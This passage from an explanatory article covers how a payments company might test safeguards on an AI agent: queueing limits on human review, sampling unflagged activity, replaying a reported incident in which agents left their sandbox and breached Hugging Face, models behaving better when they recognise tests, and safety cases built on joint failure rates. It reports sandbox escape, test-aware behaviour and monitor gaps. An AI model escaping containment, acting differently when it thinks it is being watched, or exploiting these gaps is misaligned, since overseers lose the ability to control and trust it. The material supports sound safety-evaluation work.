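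If the agent escalates 3% of invoices, the deputy receives 40 messages a day and can read 30. After 20 working days, 200 are unread. If she reads them in order, a new message waits almost seven working days, and the supplier stops its deliveries well before she reads it.

Having enough capacity on average doesn't guarantee prompt answers, because messages arrive in clusters. Suppose the company hires a full-time reviewer who can answer 15 messages an hour, and *a* messages arrive per hour. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and handling times, the chance that an answer takes more than *t* hours is:

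exp(−(15 − *a*)*t*)

When messages increase from 12 to 14 an hour, the share of answers that take longer than the promised hour rises from 5% to 37%. The company therefore needs to leave the reviewer some spare time.

### What the test cannot settle

A model that recognises the simulation may behave better in it than in real use. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. The payments company could compare runs where the agent mentions a test in its reasoning with runs where it does not. A large difference in behaviour would be a warning, but a small one would be weak reassurance, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

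Testing on real incidents avoids part of this problem. OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through its new monitors, and Business Today reports that they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In the original incident, the breach of Hugging Face came more than 30 hours later. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI* notes that nobody has published an independent validation of this result, and that OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active in the evaluations where the incident began. A replay cannot show whether someone will switch a monitor on.

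A company can use a recording to test a monitor but not a steering control, because the agent in the recording has already made its choices. To test a steering control, the company has to restart the agent from a point before the harmful act, add the control and let the agent choose again, as Anthropic did with its own incidents.

Tests can also miss rare situations. When OpenAI let staff use its long-running model, they saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI turned these failures into new tests and found that improving the model's performance on them also made it safer in production. This is some evidence that results from realistic tests carry over to production, at least for failures that someone has already seen.

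Checking a random sample of unflagged activity can reveal other misses. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's cheapest monitors screen some of its traffic first, and a random 5% of what they don't flag gets further review. At the payments company, 5% would be about 50 payments a day, or 12,500 in a year of 250 working days. If reviewers found nothing wrong, the company could conclude that fewer than 0.024% of unflagged payments were improper, which could still be as many as 60 a year. Reading the 50 payments would also take the deputy more than three hours a day. OpenAI sends its sample to a model, which is much cheaper but finds only the misses the model can detect.

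A test of today's agent can't show how its successor will behave. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This checks containment against current capabilities. The company deploying the agent can likewise repeat the four-way test for every new model. If harm in the "both" condition rises from one model to the next, the company has a reason to lower the agent's payment limit before the next upgrade.

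### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

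The guidelines cover alignment, containment, monitoring, approvals, pauses and incident investigations. The Indian Express notes that they do not apply to deployment. They would therefore not cover a payments agent in use, but the same form of argument would still suit it.

Suppose the company wants to claim that its agent will make no more than five improper payments a year. It expects 2,000 conflict cases a year, and its test found ten joint failures in 11,800 runs with both safeguards. The best estimate is 1.7 improper payments a year, and the upper end of the confidence interval is 3.1, so the evidence supports the claim. The company also has to state in its safety case that this conclusion assumes real conflicts resemble the simulated ones, the deputy answers as promptly as she did in the test, and the provider has not changed the model. If any of these assumptions stops being true,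 the company has to repeat the test or withdraw the claim.

A company that tested the judge only on attempts made without the channel could reach the same estimate of 1.7 by multiplying 0.85% by 10%. If the judge actually misses 49% of the remaining attempts, the true figure is 8.3 and the claim is false. The safety case should therefore use the joint failure rate, measured with both safeguards running.

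A test should also report attempts that a safeguard stopped. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi criticises OpenAI's guidelines for not counting prevented attempts as incidents. In the first row of the table of results, "channel only" and "judge only" both let 100 harmful acts through, but with the judge alone, the agent makes 1,000 attempts and the company depends entirely on the judge to catch them.

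*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes an architecture for keeping AI agents within the law, states that the chances of an unlawful act passing each safeguard can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. Because correlated failure reduces the benefit of layering, it divides the safeguards among different mechanisms, models and organisations. Yang's measurements support using different mechanisms, but they give much less reason to expect judges from different companies to fail independently. A safety case for such a design would still need a measured joint failure rate. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI sets a similar test for its own systems by asking whether the combined protections are sufficient for what a model can do and what it has access to.
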